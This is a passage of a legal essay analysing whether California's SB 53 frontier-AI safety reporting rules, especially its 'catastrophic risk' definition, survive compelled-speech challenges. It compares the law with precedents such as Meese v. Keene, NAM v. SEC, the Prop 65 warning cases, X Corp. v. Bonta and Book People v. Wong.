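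A real report might never mention a number of deaths. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do, and its second tier for weapons covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The invented model would probably belong in that tier whether the likely death toll was 60 or 6,000. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* similarly rates its model "moderate or lower risk" on Meta's own scale. The statutory threshold matters earlier, when the company decides which dangers its tests have to cover.

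### Writing that a model poses no catastrophic risk

SB 53 regulates the statements developers choose to make as well as those it requires. According to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack, a frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about its management of that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. The act excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not protected.

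Read literally, the rule covers blog posts, advertisements and executives' interviews as well as the documents that the act requires. Unlike the publishing duty, it forbids speech instead of requiring it. It may also be the part of the act that companies have most reason to fear. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Those sources could expose violations such as a public claim that contradicts a company's internal tests.

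If the developer in the example writes "Our models pose no catastrophic risk" without explaining the term, a test pointing to 200 deaths makes the sentence false under the statutory definition but not under the definition the company has always used. No court appears to have decided which reading applies.

Even if a court accepted the developer's meaning, the sentence could still mislead readers. Most of them know neither definition, and most would probably call an attack that killed 200 people a catastrophe, as the state does. A developer that reserves the word for thousands of deaths therefore has more need to explain its definition than one whose threshold is lower than California's.

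The good-faith exception would help a developer that published its definition in advance and used it consistently. But the Attorney General could reply that it was unreasonable to write the sentence without mentioning the test result, which the developer already had. The confidential summaries that large developers send to the state about risks from internal use could also hurt the developer if they described a danger that its public statements denied.

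The developer could make its own usage much safer by putting its definition and test results next to the claim. It could write, "We use 'catastrophe' to mean an event that kills thousands of people. In that sense, our tests found no catastrophic risk. They did find a risk of an attack that could kill about 200 people, which is above the threshold in California law." That passage would not mislead readers. "Our tests found no catastrophic risk" is also safer than "our models pose no catastrophic risk" because it reports what the company did without promising that no danger exists.

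Context can help readers tell which definition applies, even without a full explanation. OpenAI's warning that its voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently gives readers reason not to assume the statutory meaning there. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is a harder case. It states that the company's safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels" for release in its Meta AI product. The rule probably covers this sentence because it makes a claim about managing catastrophic risk. But Meta had just named the framework under which it tested the model, which points readers to its own definition, and the state would struggle to prove a judgment like "acceptable" false. Meta would be at risk of violating the rule only if it held evidence that it could not reasonably reconcile with the claim.

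A challenger could argue that this is a kind of compulsion, because a developer may have to explain how its own definition differs from the state's in order to use it safely, and so include a definition it did not want to mention. But the developer can avoid this by reporting the test result in plain terms without the disputed phrase.

### Free translation or the state's outline

The state would read the five documents as proof that SB 53 forces no opinion on anyone. Google writes about severe risk, Meta has its own four tests, and xAI adopted the state's definition in December and dropped it by June. The subjects they share do not come only from the state. Google published the first version of its framework in May 2024, and xAI was already organizing its policy around malicious use and loss of control in August 2025. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would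 formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. On this account, the legislature borrowed the industry's categories, and companies can hardly object to their use in the law.

A challenger would point to the documents that exist only because of the law. OpenAI built its new framework to meet legal requirements in California and in Europe, and its definition repeats the statute's figures of 50 and $1 billion. Its description of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which is nearly the statute's list. Even Meta, which defines the term for itself, closely follows the act's whistleblower rules when it promises employees a way to report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from catastrophic risk. The penalty may also affect what companies leave out. In December xAI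 committed to releasing a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The June version contains no such figure. Either fear of being held to the number or a new set of tests could explain the change.

Both readings fit the documents because the first is about viewpoint and the second is about the report's subject and outline. The evidence for free translation is strong on viewpoint, since a developer can define its terms, doubt the danger and reject the state's threshold in print. The challenger's evidence on subject and outline is enough to make the law content-based even if it compels no viewpoint. But that evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the language shared by OpenAI and xAI comes from European rules, and some of it would be there even if California had passed no law.

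These five companies are also a poor test of how much the law can compel an unwilling speaker to say. Each had a safety framework before SB 53 took effect and could translate the state's term into its existing vocabulary. A developer that had never published a framework and regarded the subject as science fiction would have to write its first one around the state's ten topics.

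## Whether a legal definition makes a loaded word neutral

California's SB 53 gives the frightening word "catastrophic" a fairly modest legal meaning. If a model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody, the attack would meet the law's threshold for harm. A developer that has to organize a report around the word can object that readers will understand it in the frightening sense. The state can answer that only the legal sense counts, because the legislature defined the word in neutral terms. Courts have ruled on similar disputes over "political propaganda", "conflict free" minerals, "slaughtered" cattle and chemicals "known" to cause cancer, and they have not always treated the legal definition as decisive. None of those rulings concerned AI, so they apply to the safety-report laws only by analogy.

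### Films that Congress called propaganda

California's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Meese v. Keene* (1987). The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who represent foreign governments and other foreign principals to register with the Department of Justice. In 1942 Congress added the term "political propaganda" to the act and defined it to cover any communication, honest or not, meant to influence the American public about a foreign country's policies or interests, or about American foreign policy. An agent who distributed such material had to label it and report to the Department how widely it had circulated. The label for films named the agent and the foreign principal and stated that registration did not mean government approval, but it did not include the words "political propaganda."

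In January 1983 the Department notified the National Film Board of Canada that three of its films, about nuclear war and acid rain, met the definition. Barry Keene, a lawyer and member of the California State Senate, wanted to show them, but he feared that opponents would call him a distributor of foreign propaganda. He cited a Gallup survey in which 49.1 percent of adults said they would be less inclined to vote for a legislative candidate who had arranged to show films classified that way. A federal district court found the term a needless slur and barred the government from applying it to the films.

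The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote that "political propaganda" popularly suggests slanted and misleading speech, but that the statutory meaning also covers accurate and respectable advocacy. The Department had used the statutory meaning evenly, since its list of registered films included one about doing business in Berlin and another about Japan's energy policy. Judges had to read the act as Congress wrote it, "not as it might be read by a layman". Stevens also relied on Keene's freedom to show the films and tell his audience that nobody had censured them. The term had been in the act for more than four decades, and the record contained no evidence that it had kept foreign films from audiences.

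Justice Blackmun, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, dissented on the First Amendment question. He argued that a definition determines which materials a statute covers but not how the statute affects speech. In his view, people shun a film that the federal government calls propaganda because of the word's ordinary meaning and the government's authority behind it. He quoted a 1983 letter in which the Justice Department told Congress that it would support a more neutral term, such as "advocacy" or "information". He also found the majority inconsistent. It had let Keene sue because he would have to take steps at each showing to protect his reputation, yet it concluded that the act placed no burden on protected expression.

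The decision is narrower than California would like because the act did not require Keene to say anything. The Department conceded that he could show the films without the label. The Canadian agency did have to attach it, but the Court noted that it was not deciding whether the labeling and reporting rules were constitutional. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *Justices See No Threat of Censorship to Foreign Ideas*, Morton Halperin of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the ruling "a very narrow decision" and was glad that the opinion was limited to the terms of that act.

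A developer under SB 53 has a stronger claim than Keene in one respect, since it must write and publish a report and he had no duty to speak. *Meese* still helps California because it allows a legislature to give a regulated category an emotive name without automatically violating the First Amendment, and it requires a challenger to show more than a survey in which the public dislikes the name. Keene's poll was enough to give him standing but not to win the case. Stevens also approved of the act's general method of compelling some information and letting the speaker add more, but that approval does not bind later courts because he was not ruling on the disclosure duties.

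### Minerals that were not "conflict free"

Trade in gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and its neighbors helped to finance armed groups there. In 2010 Congress told publicly traded companies to investigate the sources of these minerals in their products, and defined a product as "DRC conflict free" if it contained no minerals that directly or indirectly financed or benefited those groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, wrote the detailed rule. A company that could not conclude after investigating that a product was "conflict free" had to list it in a report to the SEC and on its own website, and describe it as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

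The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, objected only to that phrase. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed with the association in April 2014 and again after a rehearing, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). Writing for two of the three judges, Judge Randolph called the phrase a metaphor, since minerals do not fight wars. He wrote that the rule compelled a company "to confess blood on its hands" by telling customers that its products were ethically tainted, even if it condemned the war and had only a distant connection to it.

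The SEC argued that the phrase was factual because Congress had defined it. The majority rejected the argument and adopted a warning from the Association's brief that, if a definition were enough, the government could "skew public debate by forcing companies to use the government's preferred language". Congress could, for example, define "fair trade" factually and then make a company announce that its coffee was not fair trade, however strongly the company disagreed. The majority also compared the rule with the slogans in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. *First Amendment Conflict Over Conflict Minerals*, an essay from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, calls the comparison odd because Congress had supplied a definition. But the majority was objecting to the reliance on a statutory definition, which it thought does little for a reader who sees only the slogan.

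*Meese* did not help the SEC. The majority pointed out that Keene had no disclosure duties and that the label on the Canadian films did not contain the contested words. *Meese* did not suggest that Congress could make filmmakers call their own work propaganda, however it defined the term.

Judge Srinivasan's dissent is the best short argument that a legal definition can make a loaded word neutral. The manufacturers accepted that they had to investigate their products and list the ones that failed. He presumed they would also accept describing those products in the words of the statutory definition, and he saw no reason why a shorthand for that definition should change the constitutional answer. A product either met the definition or did not, the shorthand appeared inside a longer account of the company's investigation, and the company could explain it however it liked. The SEC had offered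 sample text in which a company attributed the phrase to the federal securities laws.

Srinivasan accepted that Congress could not redefine "peace" as "war" and then make companies use the word, or turn an opinion into a fact by defining it. Readers would still take "environmentally unsustainable" as an opinion even if the law tied it to a measured quantity of ozone. Both sides therefore looked beyond the legal definition, but they disagreed about whether readers would take "not conflict free" as a description of a supply chain or as an accusation.

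Most of the disclosure requirements survived. Companies still had to trace their minerals and file reports, and the panel rejected the Association's other legal challenges to the rule. According to Srinivasan's dissent, some companies, including Canon, went on to report the same information in words close to the definition. The full court declined to rehear the case in November 2015, and the trial court entered final judgment in April 2017, according to *NAM, Chamber of Commerce, and BRT v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a page by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the groups that sued.

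Two details matter for anyone using the ruling to defend SB 53. The other reporting duties survived because the Association had not challenged them under the First Amendment, so the court never held that they were constitutional. The majority was also unsure whether Congress had required the phrase. In a separate 2014 opinion, Srinivasan read the statute as containing no "magic words" and traced the obligation to use the phrase to the SEC's rule. A similar problem could arise in New York. If the new office in the Department of Financial Services issued a template with a box marked "catastrophic risk: found / not found", developers could make the manufacturers' argument.

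The alternatives the Association proposed also help California. It suggested that companies could "use their own language to describe their products", or that the government could publish its own list from information companies sent in. The majority held in 2014 that the SEC had not shown that either would be less effective. SB 53 follows the first suggestion in the public reports it requires.

### Meat labels and a permitted synonym

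Between its two conflict minerals rulings, the D.C. Circuit decided *American Meat Institute v. USDA* en banc, meaning with all its judges. The case concerned a 2013 Department of Agriculture rule that required labels on cuts of meat to list where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The challengers were trade associations of livestock producers, feedlot operators and meat packers (D.C. Circuit, 2014). They wanted the court to confine *Zauderer*'s lenient test to disclosures that prevent consumers from being deceived, but the court refused. It upheld the labels because of the government's longstanding interest in helping consumers choose American products, according to *American Meat Institute v. Department of Agriculture*, a case summary by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

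The industry also disliked the word "slaughtered" on food packages. The court said it could understand a claim that the word carried an innuendo, but it did not have to rule on the claim because the Department allowed retailers to write "harvested" instead, and the industry did not object to that word. The Department could still have retailers tell buyers the country where the animal died while letting them choose between the two words.

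SB 53 goes further in this direction because a developer may use any accurate wording, not just one approved alternative. Meta and Google already use substitute terms when Meta tests for "net new" outcomes and Google refers to "severe" risks.

The case also left unclear what makes a disclosure controversial, and later litigants have used that uncertainty. The court required a disclosure to be "purely factual and uncontroversial" but did not define those words precisely. It suggested that a disclosure might be controversial for some reason other than a dispute about its accuracy, for example because it was one-sided or incomplete. The 2015 conflict minerals majority found this hard to reconcile with the court's treatment of the meat labels as uncontroversial, because Canada and Mexico were challenging the labels before the World Trade Organization at the time, and they won. Srinivasan instead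 concluded that a controversial topic alone cannot take a disclosure outside *Zauderer*, since the court had treated labels at the center of a trade dispute as uncontroversial.

### Chemicals "known" to cause cancer

The Ninth Circuit's cases are the most important for SB 53, because that court hears appeals from federal courts in California. Proposition 65, a California ballot measure, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses usually warned that a chemical was "known to the State of California to cause cancer". Under the law, animal experiments could be enough for the state to "know" this. A shopper who read the warning on a bag of potato chips would probably think scientists had established that the chemical was dangerous to people.

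*California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022) concerned acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some foods cooked at high temperatures. The Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction that stopped new lawsuits over missing acrylamide warnings. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2022), it did so because the science was in conflict and because a reasonable consumer would read the warning as a statement about cancer in humans when the data showed a link in mice. The statutory meaning of "known" did not save the warning, because consumers could not learn it from the label. The Ninth Circuit and the conflict minerals majority agree on this point, and *Meese* looks like a different kind of case, about a word in a statute.

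California let businesses write their own Proposition 65 warnings instead of using its standard text, which sounds like the freedom that SB 53 gives developers. But the trial judge had found that this freedom meant little, in a passage quoted in the law firm BCLP's bulletin *Ninth Circuit Upholds The Injunction Against New Cal Prop 65 Acrylamide Cases*. Private groups can sue under Proposition 65, and a business that departed from the standard warning could face a "heavy litigation burden" to prove that its own version was adequate.

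The state tried again with softer language. One new warning for acrylamide, reproduced in Mondaq's *California Adds New Options to Growing Menu of Prop 65 Warning Labels*, told consumers that many factors affect their cancer risk, including how much of the chemical they eat and how often. The dispute continued, and the Eastern District of California ruled for the Chamber in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025). The order described acrylamide as a "probable" or "likely" human carcinogen.

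The 2023 case *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* was a harder test of whether added explanation can make a required warning constitutional. It concerned the weedkiller glyphosate, which an international cancer agency had classified as probably carcinogenic but the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency had found not likely to cause cancer. During the litigation, California offered a warning that reported both views. The Ninth Circuit still struck down the requirement, because the overall message was that glyphosate was dangerous and most of the regulators who had studied it disagreed. Sellers would have had to promote one side of a scientific dispute on their own products, even though the warning also mentioned the other side.

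The same court upheld one warning, the cell phone notice in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), because it did not draw retailers into a heated political controversy. As Sokhansanj and Arnold describe it, the city made shops tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The cancer warnings may have fared differently because "known to cause cancer" stated a conclusion about the disease, while Berkeley's notice was about exceeding a federal guideline and was true whatever one thought of the health risk. The two lines of cases are still hard to reconcile completely, and a developer will prefer the later ones.

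### Applying the cases to "catastrophic risk"

| Case | Contested words | Did the law make the speaker print them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meese v. Keene* (1987) | "Political propaganda" | No | Government won |
| *NAM v. SEC* (2014, 2015) | "Not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" | Yes, with room to explain | Phrase struck down; other duties continued |
| *American Meat Institute* (2014) | "Slaughtered" | No; "harvested" would do | Labels upheld |
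| *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019) | Phone may exceed federal radiation guidelines | Yes | Notice upheld |
| Acrylamide (2022) | "Known" to cause cancer | Not formally, but other wording invited lawsuits | Court kept the ban on new lawsuits |
| Glyphosate (2023) | "Known" to cause cancer, or a longer text giving both views | Yes, some warning of danger | Requirement struck down |
| SB 53's public reports | "Catastrophic risk" | No | No ruling yet |

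The clearest difference between the cases the government won and those it lost is whether the speaker had to print the contested word. The government lost when it made a company use its words or convey a message it had composed, and won when nobody had to use the contested word. This distinction favors the public reports required by SB 53, New York's act and the Illinois statute. It favors the confidential incident reports less, especially in Illinois, where a developer can hardly give the required reasons without applying the statutory term to its own model.

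A law that requires companies to print a loaded word can survive a legal challenge, as the Berkeley notice shows. The law is more vulnerable when the word's ordinary meaning goes further than the legal definition, as it probably does with "catastrophic". To many readers an AI catastrophe suggests the collapse of society or the end of humanity, but 51 serious injuries are enough to meet the statute's definition. If California required every large developer to print "This model has been assessed for catastrophic risk as defined by state law", a challenger could argue that the sentence, though accurate, would frighten people for the same reason as the acrylamide warning, since few of them would look up the definition. SB 53 avoids this problem by leaving the word out of the required text. Any misunderstanding of the word in an actual report would result from the developer's decision to use it,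 and the developer can define it in the next sentence.

Developers must be free in practice to describe their tests in their own words, and the acrylamide litigation shows the state how enforcement can undermine that freedom. SB 53 is less vulnerable to challenge than Proposition 65 because only the Attorney General can sue, so a developer that uses unusual terms does not face suits from many private enforcers. But the state's position is weakened by the legislature's instruction that courts construe the act liberally and by penalties of up to $1 million. If the Attorney General began treating reports that avoided the phrase "catastrophic risk" as incomplete, developers would have roughly as little freedom as the food companies had. Written guidance that any clear description of the relevant tests is enough would help the state's case more than any argument in a brief.

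Letting speakers explain a required term protects them less than letting them replace it with their own words. Judge Srinivasan gave great weight to the right to explain, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on a similar point when it told Keene that he could talk to his audience. But the conflict minerals majority said in 2014 that speakers can nearly always add an explanation to compelled speech, and that this does not cure the violation. The glyphosate warning also failed, even though its text presented both sides. A state that required the statutory term but allowed a disclaimer would be relying on Judge Srinivasan's dissent.

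A developer's case can most closely resemble the manufacturers' on the question of blame. The D.C. Circuit was troubled by "conflict free" because the phrase assigned moral responsibility for a war. California's definition also assigns responsibility, since a risk is catastrophic only if the developer's work will "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. A company that reported a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense would be admitting that its product could help to kill people. However, the SEC's rule required a manufacturer that could not establish where its tin came from to publish the unfavorable phrase, whereas SB 53 lets an unsure developer say so without any adverse description. If its tests found nothing, it reports that.

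The remaining question is whether the required fact is in dispute. "We tested the model on these tasks, and it failed them" is a fact about the company's own work, and people who disagree about AI risk can agree that the test happened. Much of a safety report is less certain. A summary of a risk assessment may include a forecast of how many people an attack would kill, or a judgment that safeguards make the risk acceptable. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that transparency laws will be harder to defend when they require interpretive judgments rather than facts. Their example, an assessment of possible bias in training data, is close to an assessment of possible catastrophe. A developer could reasonably argue that these parts of the report are opinions, but they would be the developer's own opinions, whereas the glyphosate sellers had to carry someone else's.

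### Is AI catastrophe a controversial subject?

A required statement can be true and in the speaker's own words, yet still fall outside *Zauderer*'s lenient test if it is controversial. *NIFLA* made this a serious obstacle, since the Court declined to apply *Zauderer* to accurate notices partly because they mentioned abortion. If AI catastrophe is similarly controversial, SB 53 will face at least intermediate scrutiny.

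Developers have supplied much of the evidence that loss of control is a disputed risk. In June 2026 xAI still called it speculative, and Meta has written that experts disagree. Officials have made similar statements, including the Assembly committee's remark about rogue AI and the cautious findings that New York's legislature wrote in 2026. A challenger would cite these statements to argue that the matter is not settled. Under the acrylamide and glyphosate rulings, disagreement among scientists may be enough to make a required statement controversial, even if the question is not a political issue.

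The state can reasonably reply that the same documents show little disagreement among the companies about the need to test. All five companies' frameworks include safeguards against weapons assistance and cyberattacks, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. By July 2026 three states had enacted similar laws, and Sokhansanj and Arnold describe an AI transparency bill introduced by a bipartisan group in the U.S. House of Representatives. That bill concerns training data, so it is evidence of bipartisan support for AI disclosure but not of agreement about catastrophic risk. Still, the two sides of the abortion debate have no comparable record of cooperation.

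The companies' voluntary frameworks are weaker evidence for the state than it might hope. The pregnancy centers in *NIFLA* chose to talk about abortion every day, but the subject was still controversial. A speaker can join a debate and still object to the government's terms for it. A framework published under threat of a penalty is even weaker evidence, so a document such as Google's, whose first version predates SB 53, is stronger evidence for the state than one written to comply with the law.

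The opposing arguments are partly about different things, since one concerns whether the subject is controversial and the other whether the required statement is. Experts dispute whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have much less reason to dispute that a developer ran certain tests and got certain results, which is all a transparency report has to state. Judge Srinivasan applies "uncontroversial" to the statement, and so, on the whole, does the Berkeley ruling. *NIFLA* applies it to the subject, as does the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which blocked a law on social media companies' reports partly because the required topics were politically fraught. A trial judge in California would have to follow both *NIFLA* and *X Corp.*, which is the strongest reason for the state not to count on *Zauderer*.

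The case law allows a court to reach different answers for different parts of California's definition. The doubts xAI and Meta have published are mainly about loss of control, which is only one part. A court could conclude that loss of control is a controversial subject and that chemical weapons are not. Since the rest of SB 53 stays in force if a court strikes down one provision, a developer could win on loss of control and still have to report whether its model helps people make nerve agents.

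The outcome may also depend on the date at which a court measures the controversy. In its 2015 conflict minerals ruling, the D.C. Circuit asked whether judges should look to when the legislature acted, when an agency wrote its rule, or some later time, but it did not answer. The court gave the example of a federal agency that, in the 1970s, stopped an egg producers' group from advertising that eggs do not raise cholesterol. By 2015, government advisers had found no appreciable link between dietary cholesterol and blood cholesterol. Opinion about AI could change as much in far less time, and in either direction. A serious incident might persuade the doubters and make the subject uncontroversial, or it might turn AI safety into an election issue while the lawsuit was still in progress.

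## Laws that make companies rate speech in the state's categories

The rulings on loaded words favor a state that lets companies choose their own wording. California's AB 587, a 2022 social media law, let platforms define "hate speech" however they liked or report that their rules did not define it, but the Ninth Circuit still found the reporting duty likely unconstitutional. Two other federal rulings from 2024 also concerned laws that made companies judge speech by categories the state had chosen. A developer can cite all three rulings to argue that SB 53 compels speech it would rather not make, even though the act lets the developer choose the wording.

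### Hate speech and misinformation in *X Corp. v. Bonta*

AB 587 applied to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Twice a year, each had to send the Attorney General a report on its terms of service. The report had to state whether the terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and the distribution of controlled substances, and had to include any definitions. The company also had to describe any existing policies on these categories and give statistics for each, such as how many posts it had flagged or removed and how many users had appealed. A company that left out or misrepresented required information faced a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

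X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023, and in December the trial judge refused to block the law. He considered the reports factual because companies only had to identify any policies they already had. Following the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Berkeley's cell phone notice, he reasoned that a connection to a controversial issue does not make a statement controversial. He also found that the law placed little burden on speech because no company had to adopt the state's categories. He conceded that the reports did not fit the usual definition of commercial speech but applied *Zauderer*'s lenient test because two other appeals courts had applied it to social media laws in Texas and Florida.

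In September 2024, a three-judge panel reversed the district judge in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Judge Smith (2024) wrote that the law made every company reveal its "policy opinion about contentious issues". A platform that explains whether its rules treat slogans from campus protests as hate speech, or posts about election fraud as misinformation, is taking a side in a political argument. The state stressed that a company with no policy could say so. The panel thought this made little difference, because a company that declines to define misinformation has also disclosed a position, and critics will accuse it of moderating too little.

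The trial judge had asked whether the report would be accurate, while the panel asked what an accurate report would reveal about the speaker. California called the law a transparency measure, and Judge Smith replied by asking, "transparency into what?" He imagined a law requiring a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations. The disclosure would be factual and might influence some customers, but he thought it could not possibly be ordinary commercial information. He also distinguished a platform's policies, which might be commercial speech, from its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them.

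The panel applied strict scrutiny, and the state did not argue that the law could survive it. Judge Smith suggested two narrower duties that would still inform consumers. A company could disclose whether it moderated certain categories without publishing its definitions, or it could release a sample of removed posts without explaining why it had removed them. In a footnote, the panel said it was not approving either idea. The panel also did not decide whether California could make companies file their terms of service and describe in general how they enforce them, without mentioning particular categories. The Texas and Florida laws had required only general disclosures of that kind.

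X Corp. also argued that AB 587 discriminated by viewpoint, but the panel did not need to decide that. The ruling therefore helps a developer in a way that the conflict minerals case, *NAM v. SEC*, does not. The manufacturers objected to publishing the government's judgment of their products, whereas X Corp. objected to publishing its own judgment of other people's posts. A developer that relies on *X Corp.* has to show that the report makes it express its own opinion on a contested public question, but not that SB 53 makes it express the government's opinion.

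In February 2025 California settled with X Corp. before trial and agreed not to enforce the provisions that the panel had found likely unconstitutional.

### Reports on harm to children in *NetChoice v. Bonta*

A few weeks earlier, the same three judges had ruled on another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. It required online businesses to write a Data Protection Impact Assessment for every service that children were likely to use. Each assessment had to identify any risk of "material detriment to children" from the company's handling of data. One of the eight factors the company had to consider was whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, contacts or conduct. The company then had to write a plan, with a timeline, to reduce or eliminate the risks before children used the service. The Attorney General could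 demand the assessments, which otherwise stayed confidential.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged the act. California argued that the reports were an incidental part of a law about data. At oral argument, its lawyer suggested that a company could assess the risk of children seeing harmful material without giving an opinion on which material was harmful.

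Judge Smith (2024), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, used an example the state had supplied. A student researches eating disorders for a school project, and the service then shows the student more material on the subject. The company cannot report whether this is a risk until it decides which articles or videos about eating disorders are harmful. It then has to plan how to keep children away from them. The court concluded that the act made companies "censors for the State" because it delegated to them a decision about lawful speech that officials could not easily make themselves. As precedent, the court cited a 1968 Supreme Court case about a Dallas ordinance that required film exhibitors to tell the city whether their films were suitable for children.

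The court applied strict scrutiny again, and the state probably could not meet it. California could have offered companies incentives to provide voluntary content filters, or taught parents to use them. It could also have required reports that covered data practices and product design but did not refer to harmful content.

One passage in the opinion matters more for SB 53 than the result. A legal institute supporting the state had warned that the ruling would threaten impact assessments under other laws. Judge Smith disagreed, writing that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks potentially created by their services might not create a problem". The court was troubled that the risk in question was children's exposure to speech the state disfavored. California will surely quote this passage in any case about safety reports, but it is an aside in a ruling on another statute, and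 by writing "might" the court left the question open.

In March 2026 the same judges ruled on other parts of the act. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), they narrowed the injunction but continued to block the act's limits on using children's data and on manipulative design, because those provisions were likely too vague. *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (Marmor, 2026) lists "materially detrimental" and "well-being" among the vague terms. SB 53's word "material" is open to a similar challenge, though the figures and listed conduct around it make that definition much more precise.

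### Book ratings in *Book People v. Wong*

Texas went further than California in 2023 by passing the READER Act, which made booksellers apply the state's own definitions. To sell to public schools, a vendor had to rate every book it wished to sell them, and every book it had already sold them that was still in use, as "sexually explicit", "sexually relevant" or "no rating". Schools could not buy books rated explicit, and the vendor had to recall copies already on their shelves. Students needed a parent's written consent to borrow books rated relevant.

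The definitions came from the Texas Penal Code, but applying them took judgment. A vendor had to weigh how graphic a passage was, how often such passages appeared, and whether a reasonable person would find that the book was meant to titillate or shock. It then had to decide whether the book offended current community standards of decency. The Texas Education Agency could review a rating and send the vendor a "corrected" one. A vendor that did not adopt the correction within 60 days went on a public list of companies that schools could not buy from.

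Two bookstores and several trade groups sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled in January 2024 that they would probably win. Texas argued first that the ratings were the government's own speech, to which the First Amendment does not apply. Judge Willett (2024), in *Book People, Incorporated v. Wong*, rejected the argument for three reasons. Texas showed no history of official book ratings, and the movie and video game ratings it mentioned are voluntary. The public would attribute the ratings to the booksellers, because the agency would post them under the booksellers' names. Vendors also had to issue the ratings themselves, including any corrected ones.

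Texas then compared the ratings to nutrition labels, which would have brought them under *Zauderer*. The court held that the ratings were neither factual nor uncontroversial. A rating that depends on several factors and on community standards is a judgment, unlike a laboratory measurement of the sugar in a cereal. The ratings were already controversial, since a legislator had testified that vendors might have to ban a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel.

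The full Fifth Circuit voted nine to eight against rehearing *Book People, Incorporated v. Wong* (2024). Judge Ho, dissenting with four colleagues, argued that Texas was acting as a customer, and that customers question merchants before they buy and a merchant that dislikes the questions can lose the sale. His argument would not help California defend SB 53, which applies to developers whether or not the state buys from them. It could help a state that put the same questions to AI companies bidding for its contracts, though it did not persuade a majority of the Fifth Circuit.

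Unlike the two California cases, this one reached a final judgment on the merits in the trial court. In October 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas again found the law unconstitutional in *Book People v. Wong* (2025). The judge held that it compelled speech, was too vague and restrained speech in advance, and he permanently barred its enforcement, according to Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Orders Permanent Injunction Against Texas Book Ratings Law* (2025). Texas filed a notice of appeal two days later, the Authors Guild (2025) reported.

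### What the three laws share, and where SB 53 differs

All three laws required companies to judge speech that was mostly lawful and mostly other people's, using standards on which the public is sharply divided. The laws differed in who defined those standards, but that difference did not decide any of the cases. Texas supplied detailed definitions, AB 587 let companies write their own, and the children's act left companies to work out what "harmful" meant.

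| | AB 587 | Children's impact assessments | Texas book ratings | SB 53's public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | Users' posts | What children may encounter on its service | Books by other people | Its own model |
| Source of the standard | The company | An undefined term, "harmful" | The legislature | The legislature for the subject; the company for thresholds |
| Can it answer "none"? | Yes, expressly | Yes, after inquiring | Yes, "no rating" | Unclear |
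| Who reads the answer | The state and the public | The state, in confidence | The public | The public |
| What follows from the answer | Public criticism | A plan to reduce the risk | Bans and recalls | The company must follow its own framework |

California's best argument is in the first row. A developer that tests whether its model helps people make a nerve agent is checking its own product for a physical danger, as a carmaker does in a crash test. It does not have to decide whether a stranger's political post is hateful or a novel is indecent. Almost everyone agrees that killing more than 50 people is bad, so the argument over AI is mainly about how likely such an event is, while arguments over hate speech are about values. An outside tester could also check some of the answers by repeating the developer's experiment, which is not possible when the question is whether a novel offends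 community standards.

This distinction is weaker for language models than for cars because language models generate text. Testers have to read and judge a model's answers to find out whether it gives expert-level help with a weapon. Developers usually guard against such help by training the model to refuse some requests or by blocking some answers, which limits what lawful users can read. A challenger could describe this as the arrangement in *NetChoice*, with the developer deciding on the state's behalf which information is too dangerous.

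The state would have several replies. SB 53 excludes information available elsewhere, so a developer does not have to report that its model can recite a chemistry textbook. The act also does not tell a developer which answers to block, whereas the children's act required a plan to reduce every risk the company identified. The Ninth Circuit was worried about a broad requirement that, as the American Civil Liberties Union had pointed out, covered news about school shootings and online support for troubled teenagers. Instructions for a weapon that could kill more than 50 people are a much narrower category. The comparison would be far closer if a state made developers report how often their models produced "misinformation" or "extremism". Such a law would apply AB 587's categories to chatbots instead of users, and *X Corp.* would be the obvious precedent against it.

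### The developer's case for the comparison

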